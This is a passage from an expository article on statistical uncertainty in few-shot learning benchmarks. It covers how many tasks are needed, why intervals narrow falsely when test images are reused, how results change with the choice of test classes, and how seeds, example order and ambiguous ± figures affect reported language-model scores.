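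Whether ±2.2 is good enough depends on how large a difference the benchmark needs to detect. Suppose two methods each have a standard deviation of 8 points and run on separate sets of 90 tasks. The standard error of the difference is 8 × √(2/90), or 1.2 points. A real difference must be about 3.3 points, or 2.8 standard errors, to have an 80% chance of being detected at the usual 5% level. Detecting a one-point difference this way would take about 1,000 tasks per method. Testing both methods on the same tasks usually takes fewer, which is why FLEX fixes its tasks.

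The simulation's use of a normal curve is a smaller worry. With a true mean of 95% and a standard deviation of 5 points, 16% of the simulated tasks would have an impossible true accuracy of more than 100%, and real scores near the ceiling tend to be skewed. Skewed scores can make an interval based on a few tasks inaccurate. With 90 tasks, the effect is nearly gone. In the published results, the bootstrap intervals differ from the ordinary symmetric ones by at most about 0.2 points.

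The simulation also treats tasks as independent, although they draw on the same pool of text. TREC, a set of questions to sort by type, has only 500 test questions for all 90 tasks. Bragg and colleagues list another limitation, which is that their compute estimates come from a single model. They reason that a model that takes a lot of compute to train gives a lower bound on the number of tasks, since anyone whose method needs less can run more.

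The FLEX average is a much less precise measure of few-shot language learning in general than of performance on the benchmark's own datasets. *New Report* (2026), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes accuracy on a fixed benchmark from accuracy on the wider population of questions it represents. UniFew averaged 69.3% over the 12 FLEX datasets, and with 90 tasks on each, the interval for that average is about ±0.5 points. But its scores on single datasets run from 44.3% to 94.5%, with a standard deviation of 15 points. If the 12 were a random sample of similar datasets, the interval for the wider population would be about ±9.5 points. They aren't, so that figure is only a rough guide, but adding more tasks per dataset would barely reduce it. Reducing it would take more datasets, just as a benchmark with only five tasks needs more tasks rather than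 more test examples.

### Similar calculations in 2025 and 2026

Recent work applies the same arithmetic mainly to AI agents and to language models that act as judges. The method most similar to FLEX comes from *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026). It replaces the guess about spread with a small pilot that measures how much of the variation comes from the questions, the wording of the prompt, repeated runs and other sources. It then spends the remaining budget where that reduces the error most.

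Messing tried this on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, with a pilot of 30 questions. Differences between questions made up about 80% of the variance, so the method added new questions first and varied the prompt only after the pool had run out. Asking each question three times instead gave 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error for the same number of model calls. A pilot like this would have shown that the figure in FLEX was too low, although a standard deviation estimated from 30 results is still fairly uncertain.

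Repeated runs add little reliability in other settings too. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) studies language models that rate how appropriate a language learner's phrasing is. Running one model with one prompt five times raised a reliability coefficient, which has a maximum of 1, from 0.74 to 0.78. Using two prompts on each of two models raised it to 0.88 with four calls. When a model does the scoring, adding test items can't remove its bias towards particular systems. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) calls the extra items "futile" against that part of the error, because only additional judges average it out.

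Some benchmarks measure the variance components but don't use them to set the number of tasks. In *Science Prediction Universe*, Tu, Liu and colleagues (2026) ask agents to rank laboratory experiments by their outcome. They chose their 100 public tasks for quality, difficulty and coverage of scientific fields. On 29 of these, they ran one agent five more times. The scores, where 1 is a perfect ranking, had a standard deviation of 0.219 between task averages and 0.150 between runs of the same task. These figures support running each of the 100 tasks once, for which the formula gives a standard error of about 0.026. Running 20 tasks five times each would also take 100 runs, but the standard error would be about 0.05.

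*ReasonBENCH* (2025), which measures how much reasoning results change from run to run, justifies its 30 runs per configuration with a power calculation. The calculation shows that 30 runs are enough but doesn't determine that exact number, since 30 is more than three times the minimum it gave.

Such calculations are easy to get wrong. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) describes a planned experiment on agents' mistakes, with 288 test situations from 144 tasks and three repeats under each condition. That makes 864 results per condition, six per task. The assumed correlation between results from the same task is about 0.2, which gives a design effect of 2, so the 864 results are equivalent to roughly 430 independent ones. With that many, the experiment could reliably detect differences of 8 to 10 points. An earlier draft gave 4 to 5 points,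 but according to the current version, that figure does not follow from the paper's own formula.

Huang (2026), in *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?*, used finished benchmarks to study how early an evaluator could have stopped. Huang replayed the recorded results in random orders to find the smallest share of tasks that usually gave the same verdict as the full benchmark on which of two agents was better. The partial run also had to include every group of tasks and leave no more than a quarter of the comparisons undecided. AppWorld, which tests agents on everyday apps, needed 15% of its tasks, and SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repairs, needed 90%. On the related SWE-bench Lite, even 95% was not enough because too many comparisons were undecided. A smaller share of SWE-bench Lite was enough when Huang asked only whether one agent led by more than five or ten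 points.

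## Image classification: 600 tasks drawn from one small test set

Many few-shot image classification methods need so little computing per task that research groups run hundreds of tasks, usually 600, and publish confidence intervals narrower than ±1 point. But all 600 tasks are drawn from one test set, and some of these sets have only about a thousand images. Once every image has been used, further tasks only recombine the same images. Lafargue and colleagues found that on the smallest of their nine datasets, the interval widened from ±0.52 to ±4.50 when no image could appear twice.

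### The usual recipe

For a 5-way 5-shot task, the program picks five test classes at random and 20 images from each, 5 for the support set and 15 for the query set. After scoring the method on the 75 query images, the program puts all 100 images back and draws the next task. After 600 tasks, researchers report the mean score ± 1.96 standard errors.

Putting the images back causes the trouble. An image can't appear twice in one task, but it can appear in any number of tasks.

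DTD, a collection of texture photographs, has 840 test images, 120 in each of seven classes. The 600 tasks need 60,000 images in total, so each photograph appears about 71 times. Each task uses five of the seven classes, which allows only 21 combinations, and two tasks share 12 photographs on average. If these 840 photographs happen to be easier than most pictures of the same textures, all 600 scores are too high.

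The standard error doesn't account for the tasks reusing the same images, and running more tasks would only narrow the interval. The interval describes the range of averages to expect from new tasks built from those images. Lafargue and colleagues call this a closed interval, and their "open" interval is meant to describe the range to expect from new images.

### Using each image once

To get an open interval, the program discards every image that a task has used and stops when fewer than five classes have 20 images left. This may leave only a handful of tasks, so the program uses the multiplier from Student's t-distribution instead of 1.96.

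DTD has room for at most eight such tasks. The published averages are all multiples of 1/525, which suggests seven tasks with 75 query images each, so the program probably ran out of usable classes before it could build an eighth. The method in this example trains a simple classifier, called logistic regression, on the lists of numbers that CLIP produces for the support images. The method's interval grew from ±0.52 to ±4.50.

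Three changes account for that. Going from 600 tasks to seven widens the interval by a factor of √(600/7), or 9.3. Student's multiplier for seven results is 2.45, which widens it by another quarter. The seven scores happened to lie closer together than the 600, with a standard deviation of about 4.9 points instead of 6.5, which narrows it by a quarter.

The same method gave these intervals on all nine datasets:

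| Dataset | Test images | Usual interval | Interval without reuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| DTD (textures) | 840 | ±0.52 | ±4.50 |
| VGG Flower | 1,425 | ±0.23 | ±0.84 |
| Aircraft | 1,500 | ±0.85 | ±5.59 |
| CUB (birds) | 1,770 | ±0.28 | ±1.88 |
| Omniglot (handwritten characters) | 13,180 | ±0.49 | ±0.89 |
| Fungi | 13,463 | ±0.88 | ±1.89 |
| Traffic Signs | 39,252 | ±0.87 | ±0.92 |
| MSCOCO (everyday objects) | 151,545 | ±0.78 | ±0.63 |
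| Quickdraw (sketches) | 7,710,295 | ±0.66 | ±0.36 |

On Quickdraw, the usual interval is wider than the open one only because it comes from fewer tasks. The 600 tasks use less than 1% of the drawings, so hardly any drawing appears twice, and the usual interval is in effect already an open one. Judging by the widths, the program ran about 2,000 tasks without reusing drawings.

Lafargue and colleagues published 36 pairs of intervals, and the interval without reuse is on average 4.0 times as wide as the usual one. In one sentence of their preprint they reverse this, describing the usual intervals as 3.8 times larger, but in the abstract of the journal version they write of a "notable underestimation" by the usual method, which agrees with their numbers. The ratio ranges from 0.55 to 11.3 and depends mostly on the size of the test set, so the average isn't much use for any particular benchmark.

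miniImageNet lies in between. Its 20 test classes have 600 images each, or 12,000 in all. A 5-way 1-shot task with 16 query images per class uses 85 images, so about 140 tasks fit without reuse. Chen and colleagues' results typically have an interval of ±0.8 from 600 tasks, which would grow to about ±1.7 with only 140. In their comparison, MAML leads ProtoNet by two points, and the two intervals, which are currently separate, would then overlap.

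### In defence of ±0.52

The ±0.52 reported on DTD is arithmetically correct. For a fixed set of 840 images, the 600 tasks are independent draws from all the tasks that can be built from them, and the interval describes how far the average over those draws may be from the average over all such tasks. This is useful to someone who reruns a published experiment on the same benchmark to check the score. The interval does not support a general conclusion that one method recognises textures better than another, because that conclusion also covers textures outside the 840 photographs.

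The open interval doesn't quite answer that question either, because its ±4.50 applies to the seven-task average of 84.00%, while the 600-task average was 79.59%. Both averages come from the same photographs, so the 4.4-point gap is almost entirely luck in how the program divided the photographs into seven tasks. Averaging over 600 overlapping tasks removes most of that luck. The 600-task average should therefore be more accurate than the seven-task average for new photographs of the same textures, though less accurate than ±0.52 suggests. Its real margin is somewhere between ±0.52 and ±4.50, but neither procedure calculates it.

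Skewed scores are another problem with so few tasks. On VGG Flower, the open interval around 99.39% extends to 100.23%, which is impossible. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) describes a related problem in language-model tests, where intervals that rely on the central limit theorem (the result behind the usual 1.96) are inaccurate when a benchmark has few questions. Student's multiplier doesn't correct for skew, because it also assumes roughly normal scores.

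### Hard tasks and easy tasks

Much of the spread in scores comes from differences between tasks. Telling a lion from a school bus is easier than telling two breeds of dog apart, and an unusual support photograph can lower the score on an otherwise easy task.

In *Uniform Sampling over Episode Difficulty* (2021), Arnold, Dhillon and colleagues trained several few-shot methods, including ProtoNet and MAML, on miniImageNet and the larger tieredImageNet, and computed the difficulty of 10,000 test tasks. They define a task's difficulty as the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gives to the correct query labels, so a lower probability means a harder task.

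Task difficulty roughly followed a normal distribution. A standard test on samples of 50 tasks rejected normality 14% of the time on miniImageNet and 17% on tieredImageNet, compared with the 5% expected if the distribution were exactly normal.

A task that was hard for one model was usually hard for others too, though there were plenty of exceptions. Arnold and colleagues call difficulty "largely independent" of the training method and the network, which is a bit strong. Between a four-layer network and a 12-layer one, the rank correlation of task difficulties ranged from 0.49 to 0.72, depending on the method. (A correlation of 1 would mean identical rankings.) Difficulty was more stable within a single training run. Arnold and colleagues followed the 50 easiest and 50 hardest of 1,000 tasks while the models trained, and the hardest group stayed harder on average throughout.

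For someone with only one task to solve, this spread matters more than the benchmark's average. In the DTD example, single scores had a standard deviation of 6.5 points. About half of that variance comes from having only 75 query images per task. The rest is variation in true accuracy, with a standard deviation of about 4.6 points, so a method that averages 80% could have a true accuracy anywhere from about 71% to 89% on a particular texture task. A narrower interval around the average wouldn't make accuracy on that task easier to predict. Shimabucoro et al. (2024), in *Evaluating the Evaluators*, conclude that current methods, benchmarks and validation strategies can't give a reliable picture of performance on individual tasks, although they provide enough information to choose between methods for a given task.

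### Comparing methods on the same tasks

Two methods are easier to compare when they run on the same tasks, because the difficulty of each task affects both. Suppose method A scores 60%, 75% and 90% on three tasks and method B scores 58%, 71% and 87%. Each method's scores have a standard deviation of about 15 points, but the differences between the methods are 2, 4 and 3 points, with a standard deviation of 1 point.

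The algebra is short. Let a be A's score on a task minus A's average, and b the same for B. Then

(a − b)² = a² + b² − 2ab

Averaging over tasks turns the squares into variances and the product ab into the covariance:

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

The covariance is positive if both methods tend to do better than usual on the same tasks. If the two methods have the same standard deviation s and their scores have correlation r, this becomes

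Var(A − B) = 2s² (1 − r)

When two methods are tested on separate tasks, the correlation between their scores, r, is zero. Lafargue and colleagues plotted two methods on the same Traffic Signs tasks and found a correlation of 0.675. Pairing the methods in this way makes the interval for the difference between them 43% narrower, which would otherwise require about three times as many tasks. If the tasks that were hard for one method were quite different from those that were hard for the other, r would be near zero and pairing would not narrow the interval.

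They then compared six combinations on each of the nine datasets. Each combination used either CLIP or DINO (a network trained on unlabelled pictures) to process the images, and one of three methods to learn the task: logistic regression, fine-tuning (which retrains the whole network on the support set), or nearest class centroid (which averages the support examples of each class and picks the closest average). Six combinations make 15 pairs, so nine datasets give 135 comparisons.

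| How they compared the methods | Conclusive comparisons out of 135 |
|---|---|
| Usual intervals, with reuse | 114 |
| Separate intervals, without reuse | 57 |
| Paired differences, without reuse | 94 |

At least 20 of the 114 conclusions from the usual intervals therefore disappeared in the paired test. (Lafargue and colleagues give the number as 12, which doesn't fit their own totals.)

Pairing explains only part of the rise from 57 to 94, because some of the extra 37 conclusions would have appeared with a better test alone. In the first two rows, a comparison counts as conclusive only if the two intervals don't overlap. For two equally wide intervals, this requires the gap between the methods to exceed 3.9 standard errors of a single method's score. An ordinary test of the difference, on separate tasks, requires 2.8, and pairing with a correlation of 0.675 lowers this to 1.6.

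Fine-tuning requires the most computation of the three methods, but in paired comparisons using the same network, it was significantly better than another method in only four of 36 cases and significantly worse in 14. Lafargue and colleagues add that fine-tuning depends on its settings, so other settings might give better results.

Pairing becomes unreliable when both methods are nearly perfect. On one-shot bird tasks, DINOv2 (a newer version of DINO) got the same score on every task with fine-tuning as with logistic regression, so the published difference is 0.000 ± 0.000. This doesn't prove that the methods will never differ on a new photograph. Even if they differed on one task in a hundred, the roughly 175 tasks here would show no difference about 17% of the time.

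A paired comparison between a new method and an old one also requires the old method's score on every task and the seed that produced the tasks, but most papers publish only the average score. Lafargue and colleagues released the seeds, task descriptions and accuracies for their own benchmark.

### A verdict that reversed

One of the 135 comparisons reversed. On Traffic Signs, DINO with fine-tuning was significantly better than CLIP with nearest class centroid under the usual confidence intervals, but significantly worse under the paired test without reuse. Lafargue and colleagues infer that a method can do better than another on one particular dataset but worse on the wider distribution its images came from.

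Banning reuse barely changed the width of the interval for Traffic Signs, probably because the dataset has 39,252 images, so 600 tasks use each one only about one and a half times. The average score, however, fell by 6.0 to 9.3 points in all four published results for this dataset. These drops are too large to be due to chance, since the intervals extend only about one point on either side.

Unequal class sizes can explain the difference. When the program puts images back after each task, every class is equally likely to appear in the next one. When it discards them, the small classes run out and later tasks contain only large classes, so the two procedures average over different mixtures of tasks. The same thing seems to have happened on MSCOCO, where scores fell by about 4 points, and on Fungi, where they rose by 4 to 5. Both changes are again too large for the confidence intervals to account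 for.

On Traffic Signs, DINO's averages fell by 8.1 and 9.3 points and CLIP's by 6.0 and 7.0. DINO's extra loss of about two points is enough to turn a small lead into a deficit. If this explanation is right, the reversal had little to do with reusing images. A method can still be better on an equal mixture of signs and worse on a mixture dominated by common signs, so a paper needs to state which mixture it used.

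### How many query images per task

When the program may use each image only once, query images become expensive. Every extra one leaves fewer images for other tasks. With C classes of N images each, and tasks with K classes, S support images and Q query images per class, the number of tasks is about

T = CN / [K (Q + S)]

On DTD, a 5-way 5-shot task with 15 query images per class uses 100 images, so the test set can supply eight tasks that share no images. With five query images per class it can supply 16, and with one, 28. But a task with few query images gives a noisy score, and most of its images go to the support set.

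Lafargue and colleagues show that the variance of the average has the form

(K / NC) × (αQ + β/Q + γ)

As Q increases, the αQ term grows because larger tasks mean fewer tasks, while the β/Q term shrinks because more query images make each score more precise. If α is positive, the variance is smallest at Q = √(β/α). The size of the dataset scales the whole expression, so it doesn't affect the best Q. The best Q increases with the number of shots, S, because β is proportional to S. If the support set already takes ten images from each class, it makes sense to test it on more query images.

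Nobody knows α and β in advance for a real dataset, so they found the best values by trial:

| Support images per class | Best number of query images per class |
|---|---|
| 1 | about 1 |
| 5 | about 5 |
| 10 | about 7 |

All three are well below the customary 15. In a simulation with two artificial classes and at least 20 shots, the best design was a single large task, which is ordinary training and testing. FLEX recommended almost the opposite, about 470 test examples per task, because it could reuse the same texts and was limited by computing time.

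Using the best Q raised the number of conclusive paired comparisons only from 94 to 97. On DTD, according to the variance formula from the language benchmarks, cutting the query images from 15 to five leaves the standard error almost unchanged, because there are twice as many tasks but each gives a noisier score. Most of the improvement comes from Student's t multiplier, which falls from 2.36 for eight tasks to 2.13 for 16.

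### Twenty test classes out of thousands

Even tasks that share no images can share classes. DTD has seven test classes and each task uses five, so any two tasks have at least three classes in common. Lafargue and colleagues treat both the classes and the images as fresh draws, but with so few classes, the open interval accounts for new photographs of the same seven textures much better than for new textures.

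Setlur, Li and Smith (2021), in *Two Sides of Meta-Learning Evaluation*, tested how much the choice of classes matters. They collected a pool of 120 unused ImageNet classes and took two trained models whose true accuracies over the whole pool differed by 0.5 points. One was a ProtoNet, which compares each query image with the average support example of each class. The other fitted a ridge regression, a simple linear model, to each support set. They drew 20 classes from the pool, the same number as in miniImageNet's test set, and tested both models on 20,000 tasks from those classes. They repeated this with 100 different draws.

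Using 20,000 tasks nearly eliminates the effect of which tasks are chosen. Even so, the worse model came out ahead in 15 of the 100 draws, and in another 25 the better model's lead was more than twice its true size.

They repeated the experiment with a pool of 552 classes, varying the number of classes used for training and testing:

| Training classes | Test classes per draw | True lead | Wrong model ahead | Lead overstated by more than 0.5 points |
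|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 20 | 0.5 points | 20% | 24% |
| 64 | 20 | 1.0 point | 10% | 12% |
| 64 | 160 | 0.5 points | 0% | 7% |
| 351 | 20 | 0.5 points | 9% | 15% |
| 351 | 160 | 0.5 points | 0% | 1% |

The error rates in the first experiment imply that the difference between the two models varies with the choice of 20 classes, with a standard deviation of roughly 0.5 to 0.7 points. Pairing can't remove this variation, because both models were already tested on the same classes. For similar pairs of models, a lead of less than about 1 to 1.5 points on miniImageNet is therefore weak evidence that the leading model would also do better on other classes. Setlur and colleagues note that some published improvements are smaller than one point.

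Using more test classes fixes this problem, at least for classes of a similar kind. With 160 test classes, the wrong model never came out ahead in 100 draws. Setlur and colleagues therefore recommend supplementing the small benchmarks with ones that have more classes, such as tieredImageNet, which has 160 for testing. Training on more classes also helped, though less.

A different kind of class can still reverse the ranking of two methods. On 5-way 5-shot miniImageNet tasks, a method that fits a support vector machine (another linear classifier) to each support set scored 77.72%, against 76.22% for ProtoNet. Setlur and colleagues also ran both methods on pictures of shoes, where each task was to recognise a combination of two attributes, and none of the test attributes had appeared in training. With five examples of each kind, ProtoNet scored 74.67% and the support vector machine 72.84%.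 The confidence intervals were no wider than ±0.15 points on either benchmark, too narrow to explain the reversal.

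## Language models: which random choice was varied, and what the figure after ± means

Image papers usually test one trained network on 600 tasks, so the meaning of their ± is fairly clear. Language-model papers vary many more things. One "± 2" may come from five orderings of the same examples and another from five separately trained models, and either figure may be a standard deviation, a standard error or a confidence interval. Readers who don't know what was varied and which statistic was reported may think a stable method is unstable, or mistake a lucky result for an improvement.

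### The choices that move a score

Pecher, Srba and Bielikova (2024), in *A Survey on Stability of Learning with Limited Labelled Data*, reviewed 415 papers that deal with chance effects in models trained or prompted with few labels. In 254 of them, the researchers only acknowledged the problem, typically by repeating the run and reporting an average. The other 161 studied it more closely. This is how many of those looked at each choice, for few-shot prompting and for fine-tuning:

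| Random choice | Prompting (96 papers) | Fine-tuning (35 papers) |
|---|---|---|
| Which examples the model receives | 51 | 6 |
| Wording or format of the prompt | 46 | 0 |
| Order of the examples or training data | 37 | 11 |
| Starting weights | does not apply | 13 |
| "Random seed", with no finer breakdown | 7 | 20 |
| Split into training and test data | 3 | 4 |

Prompting doesn't change the model's weights, so there are no starting weights to vary. In most of the fine-tuning papers, one seed set both the starting weights and the order of the training data, so the two varied together.

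The counts show what researchers have paid attention to, which may not be what matters most. Few papers vary the split into training and test data, yet one study that varied nearly everything found that the split had the largest effect. The number of runs ranges from three to 1,000, and Pecher and colleagues found that most papers give no reason for the number they chose.

In 2021 and 2022, research groups reported that reordering the same examples in a prompt could change GPT-3's accuracy by tens of percentage points, and could move a model from near the best published score to near random guessing. According to the survey, some groups later found that longer prompts or larger models reduced the effect, while others found no reduction or an increase.

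### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

*Order Matters*, a 2025 paper on prompting (not the detector study of the same name), compares the effect of reordering the examples in a prompt with the effect of choosing different ones. Li, Wang and colleagues drew ten sets of examples for each dataset, put each set in ten random orders, and tested every combination on 500 questions with each of 15 models, the newest of which was GPT-5 nano.

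The effect of order is the standard deviation over the ten orders of each set, averaged over the sets. The effect of the choice of examples is the standard deviation over the ten sets for each order, averaged over the orders. Across all models and datasets, the effect of order was 1.97 points and the effect of the choice of examples was 2.25. For GPT-5 nano, order had the larger effect, at 2.34 points against 1.98.

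So the effect of order is far smaller than the early reports suggested, but still large enough to reverse the ranking of two methods that are a point or two apart. Part of this effect comes from the limited number of questions. If two orders are equally good overall but the model answers one question in ten correctly under only one of them, scores on 500 questions will vary between orders by chance alone, with a standard deviation of about 1 point.

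The near-equality of the two figures is also weaker evidence than it looks. Some orders may suit only certain examples, and that variation enters both calculations:

(spread over orders)² = (effect of order alone)² + (effect of the combination)²

(spread over example sets)² = (effect of examples alone)² + (effect of the combination)²

If the combination accounts for most of the variation, the two spreads will be nearly equal whatever the separate effects are.

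The effect of example order depends on the model. *Many-Shot CoT-ICL* repeats its main experiment with newly drawn examples and five random orders. On number theory problems, the scores of Qwen3-14B, a model that reasons before answering, had a standard deviation of 0.3 to 0.9 points between orders. On geometry problems, the standard deviation for the older and smaller Llama-3.1-8B was 3.6 to 8.1 points.

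The paper generally finds that the variation grows with the number of worked examples, but in this repeat Qwen3-14B's standard deviation was 0.9 points with 16 examples and 0.8 with 128. Five orders are too few to tell whether this model is an exception, because if scores are normally distributed, the true standard deviation could be anywhere from 0.6 to 2.9 times the one computed from five runs.

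Scores can also vary when the prompt stays the same, because the model picks its words partly at random. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) reports 20 runs for each of nine models, with only the seed changed. On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition with 30 questions, accuracy varied by up to 15%. One extra correct answer raises accuracy by 3.3 percentage points. This randomness affects any few-shot score based on sampled answers, so a study of example order has to average it out or turn sampling off.

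### Isolating one choice

Researchers can measure the effect of example order by changing only the order and keeping everything else fixed, but the result may apply only to the examples they happened to use.

Suppose that with example set A, the first order scores 80% and the second 70%, while with set B the scores are reversed. Someone who tests only one set will conclude that one order is ten points better, but which order that is depends on the set. Averaging each order's scores over both sets gives 75% for both orders, which hides the ten-point difference within each set. To measure that difference, one has to compute the spread within each set and then average the spreads.

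Pecher and colleagues built a procedure on this idea in *On Sensitivity of Learning with Limited Labelled Data* (2024). To measure the effect of order in prompting, it works as follows:

1. Choose one setting of everything else: the data split, the pool of labelled data and the examples in the prompt.
2. Test ten orders under that setting and compute the standard deviation of the ten scores.
3. Repeat this for 20 settings and average the 20 standard deviations. This average is the effect of order.
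4. Average the ten scores within each setting and compute the standard deviation of the 20 averages. This is the joint effect of everything else.
5. Run another 200 tests in which everything varies, to get the overall standard deviation.

An importance score then compares them:

importance = (effect of order − effect of everything else) / overall standard deviation

A score of zero means that order causes as much variation as all the other choices together, so a choice with a negative score may still matter.

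The researchers compared their procedure with the simpler one on SST2, a set of film-review sentences to label as positive or negative. Each prompt had two examples per class. The figures are standard deviations, in points of F1, a score that combines precision and recall:

| Model and choice varied | Rest fixed at one setting | Averaged over 20 settings | Everything varied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5, order | 3.01 | 0.87 | 2.24 |
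| Flan-T5, examples | 3.19 | 2.12 | 2.24 |
| Zephyr-7B, order | 0.96 | 0.46 | 1.04 |
| Zephyr-7B, examples | 0.41 | 0.74 | 1.04 |

With the other random choices fixed at one setting, order seemed to affect Zephyr-7B more than twice as much as the choice of examples did. Averaged over settings, the choice of examples had the larger effect. For Flan-T5, order alone seemed to cause more variation at the fixed setting than all the random choices together. This can happen at a single setting but not on average, because the overall variance equals the average variance within settings plus the variance between them. The drop from 3.01 to 0.87 is also too large to be explained by having only ten orders, so the effect of order must have depended heavily on the setting.

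A third approach is to change the program's main seed and attribute the resulting variation to whichever random choice is under study. For Zephyr-7B, this gave between 1.05 and 1.19 points for each of the four choices examined, but all four figures measure the overall variation rather than the effect of a single choice.

The averaged figures are useful for ranking the choices, but they can't be read as shares of the overall variance. If the choices acted independently, the squares of their effects would sum to no more than the overall variance. For Flan-T5, the squares for order, examples, data split and labelled pool sum to almost three times the overall variance, probably because changing the split or the pool also changes which examples end up in the prompt, so the same variation is counted more than once.

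Across seven text datasets, the choice of examples was usually the most important factor in prompting. The order of the examples mattered little when there were two classes and more when there were many. That fits the later results of *Order Matters*, whose classification datasets all have at least four classes. Very short prompt formats made order important in many cases where it had not been before, though the larger models were less affected. The models in these tests were small even for 2024, so the procedure is now more useful than the particular rankings.

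The 2026 results for Llama-3.1-8B show even more clearly that sensitivity to order depends on the examples. With 32 worked geometry solutions from the dataset, the standard deviation between orders was 8.1 points. It fell to 1.1 points when the model had generated the 32 solutions itself, and the average score rose from 22.2% to 35.9%. The pattern was the same for every prompt length tested. A claim that the model is sensitive to order is therefore incomplete unless it describes the examples.

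The main drawback of averaging over settings is the number of runs. Measuring one choice takes 200, and the overall figure takes another 200. That is manageable for prompting a small model, but few groups would have the compute to do it for a method that trains a large one. An alternative that needs fewer runs is to vary everything at once and report the overall spread, without claiming to know its cause.

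### Two standard deviations in one table

The FLEX paper contains an example of how ± can mislead. Bragg and colleagues compared their model, UniFew, with an earlier method, Distributional Signatures, on Amazon reviews. Each task is to sort reviews into five product categories after seeing one review from each. The table lists Distributional Signatures at 62.7 ± 0.7 and UniFew at 82.1 ± 8.5. According to the caption, the figures in brackets are standard deviations. UniFew therefore seems far more accurate, but its accuracy also seems to vary about 12 times as much.

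The 0.7 comes from *Few-shot Text Classification with Distributional Signatures* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2019), which introduced the earlier method, tested it on 1,000 tasks and averaged the results over five seeds. The unrounded figure is 62.66 ± 0.67, where 0.67 measures how much the five averages differ. It can't be the spread over single tasks, because even if every task were equally hard, a standard deviation that small would need about 5,200 test reviews per task, and the five categories contain only 5,000 in all.

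UniFew's 8.5 is fairly clearly a spread over tasks, though the caption doesn't say so. In the same paper's full results on the main benchmark, UniFew's standard deviation on Amazon reviews is 7.5 points, and the interval for the mean of 90 tasks is ±1.56. Dividing 7.5 by √90 and multiplying by 1.96 gives 1.55, which suggests that the 7.5 is a spread over tasks. The 8.5 is about the same size, and a spread over averages of many tasks would be much smaller.

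To compare the two figures, we can convert both to 95% confidence intervals for the mean. For Distributional Signatures, the interval over five seeds is ±0.8 (2.776 × 0.67 / √5). If UniFew ran on 90 tasks here too, its interval is about ±1.8. Both averages are fairly precise, and UniFew's lead of 19 points is not in doubt. We can't tell from the table which method varies more from one task to the next.

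Most of the 0.67 for Distributional Signatures probably comes from training. Bao and colleagues also tested a simple baseline that needs no training, because it labels each review by finding the most similar support example with fixed word representations. Its score still varied between seeds, with a standard deviation of 0.14, and only the draw of tasks can have caused that. Multiplying 0.14 by √1,000 gives the baseline's approximate spread over single tasks, which is more than four points. Bao and colleagues averaged each seed's scores over tasks before computing the standard deviation, so their figures don't show this spread.

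### One trained model or the training method

The same distinction applies whenever a study tests the model from each seed on its own set of tasks. Suppose researchers train a model three times with different seeds and test each version on a separate set of 600 tasks. The three versions average 70.2%, 71.0% and 69.4%, and each version's task scores have a standard deviation of 11 points.

For the first version alone, the interval over tasks is

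1.96 × 11 / √600 = 0.9 points

The mean of the three averages is also 70.2%, and their standard deviation is 0.8 points. With three results, Student's t-distribution has two degrees of freedom and a multiplier of 4.303, so the interval over seeds is

4.303 × 0.8 / √3 = 2.0 points

A third calculation is tempting. It treats all 1,800 task scores as independent results and gives ±0.5.

| Calculation | Result | What the interval describes |
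|---|---|---|
| 600 tasks, first version | 70.2 ± 0.9 | This trained model, on other tasks of the same kind |
| Three seeds | 70.2 ± 2.0 | The training method, averaged over new training runs |
| 1,800 tasks pooled | 70.2 ± 0.5 | These three trained models, averaged, on other tasks |

The first interval is the right one for someone who plans to download that particular model. Someone claiming that one training method is better than another needs the second. A rival method's average of 71.5% would lie outside the ±0.9 and ±0.5 intervals but well inside the ±2.0 interval. All three intervals have the same centre and could appear in a paper as "95% CI".

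The interval over seeds is wide mainly because there are only three seeds. Ten seeds with the same standard deviation would narrow it to about ±0.6. Testing each of the three versions on 6,000 tasks instead of 600 would narrow it only to about ±1.7, for the same reason that larger test sets can't make up for too few tasks in FLEX.

The meaning of the spread over seeds also depends on whether the seeds share test tasks. In this example, each version had its own tasks, so the differences between the three averages partly reflect which tasks each version drew. If all three versions had run on the same 600 tasks, an easy set would have raised all three scores, and the spread over seeds would not have shown it. Sharing tasks is still better for comparing two methods, but the interval over seeds then applies only to those tasks.

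### Why the number of runs matters

A hospital that will label five scans and train one model needs the standard deviation, because it will get a single result. Someone comparing the averages of two methods needs the standard error or, better, a confidence interval. A standard deviation calculated from a handful of runs is only a rough guide to the next result. In the example above, a 95% range for a fourth training run would be about ±4.0 points around the mean.

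Suppose a paper reports 70 ± 2 from five runs without defining the ±:

| If the 2 is | The 95% interval for the mean is |
|---|---|
| A standard deviation | ±2.5 |
| A standard error | ±5.6 |
| Already a 95% interval | ±2.0 |

The number of runs matters as much as what the figure after ± means. If a paper reports ±2 and the 2 is a standard deviation, the 95% confidence interval for the mean is ±5.0 with three runs, ±2.5 with five and ±0.9 with 20. Without the number of runs, a reader can't convert one measure of uncertainty into another or test whether two methods differ.

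Pecher and colleagues recommend reporting the lowest and highest scores. These are easy to understand, but the gap between them tends to grow with the number of runs. If scores are normally distributed, the gap averages 2.3 standard deviations for five runs and 3.7 for 20, so running more tests will make a method look less stable.

Five runs can also give a misleading average. The *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025) uses 50 runs per model on AIME 2025, with the same prompt each time, and warns that two separate sets of five runs may differ. If single runs have a standard deviation of 5 points, the difference between two five-run averages has a standard deviation of 5 × √(2/5), or 3.2 points. About one time in 20, two such averages for the same model would differ by more than six points.

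### Reporting the best seed

This applies only when researchers report the average. Some report the best run instead, which overstates the score by an amount that grows with the number of runs.

For normally distributed scores, the chance that one run stays below x standard deviations above the mean is Φ(x), the area under the normal curve to the left of x. The chance that all n runs stay below it is Φ(x)ⁿ. From this one can work out how far the best run lies above the mean on average:

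| Runs | Best run above the mean, in standard deviations | With a standard deviation of 0.8 points | With a standard deviation of 8.1 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.7 | 6.9 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 0.9 | 9.4 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.2 | 12.5 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 1.5 | 15.1 |

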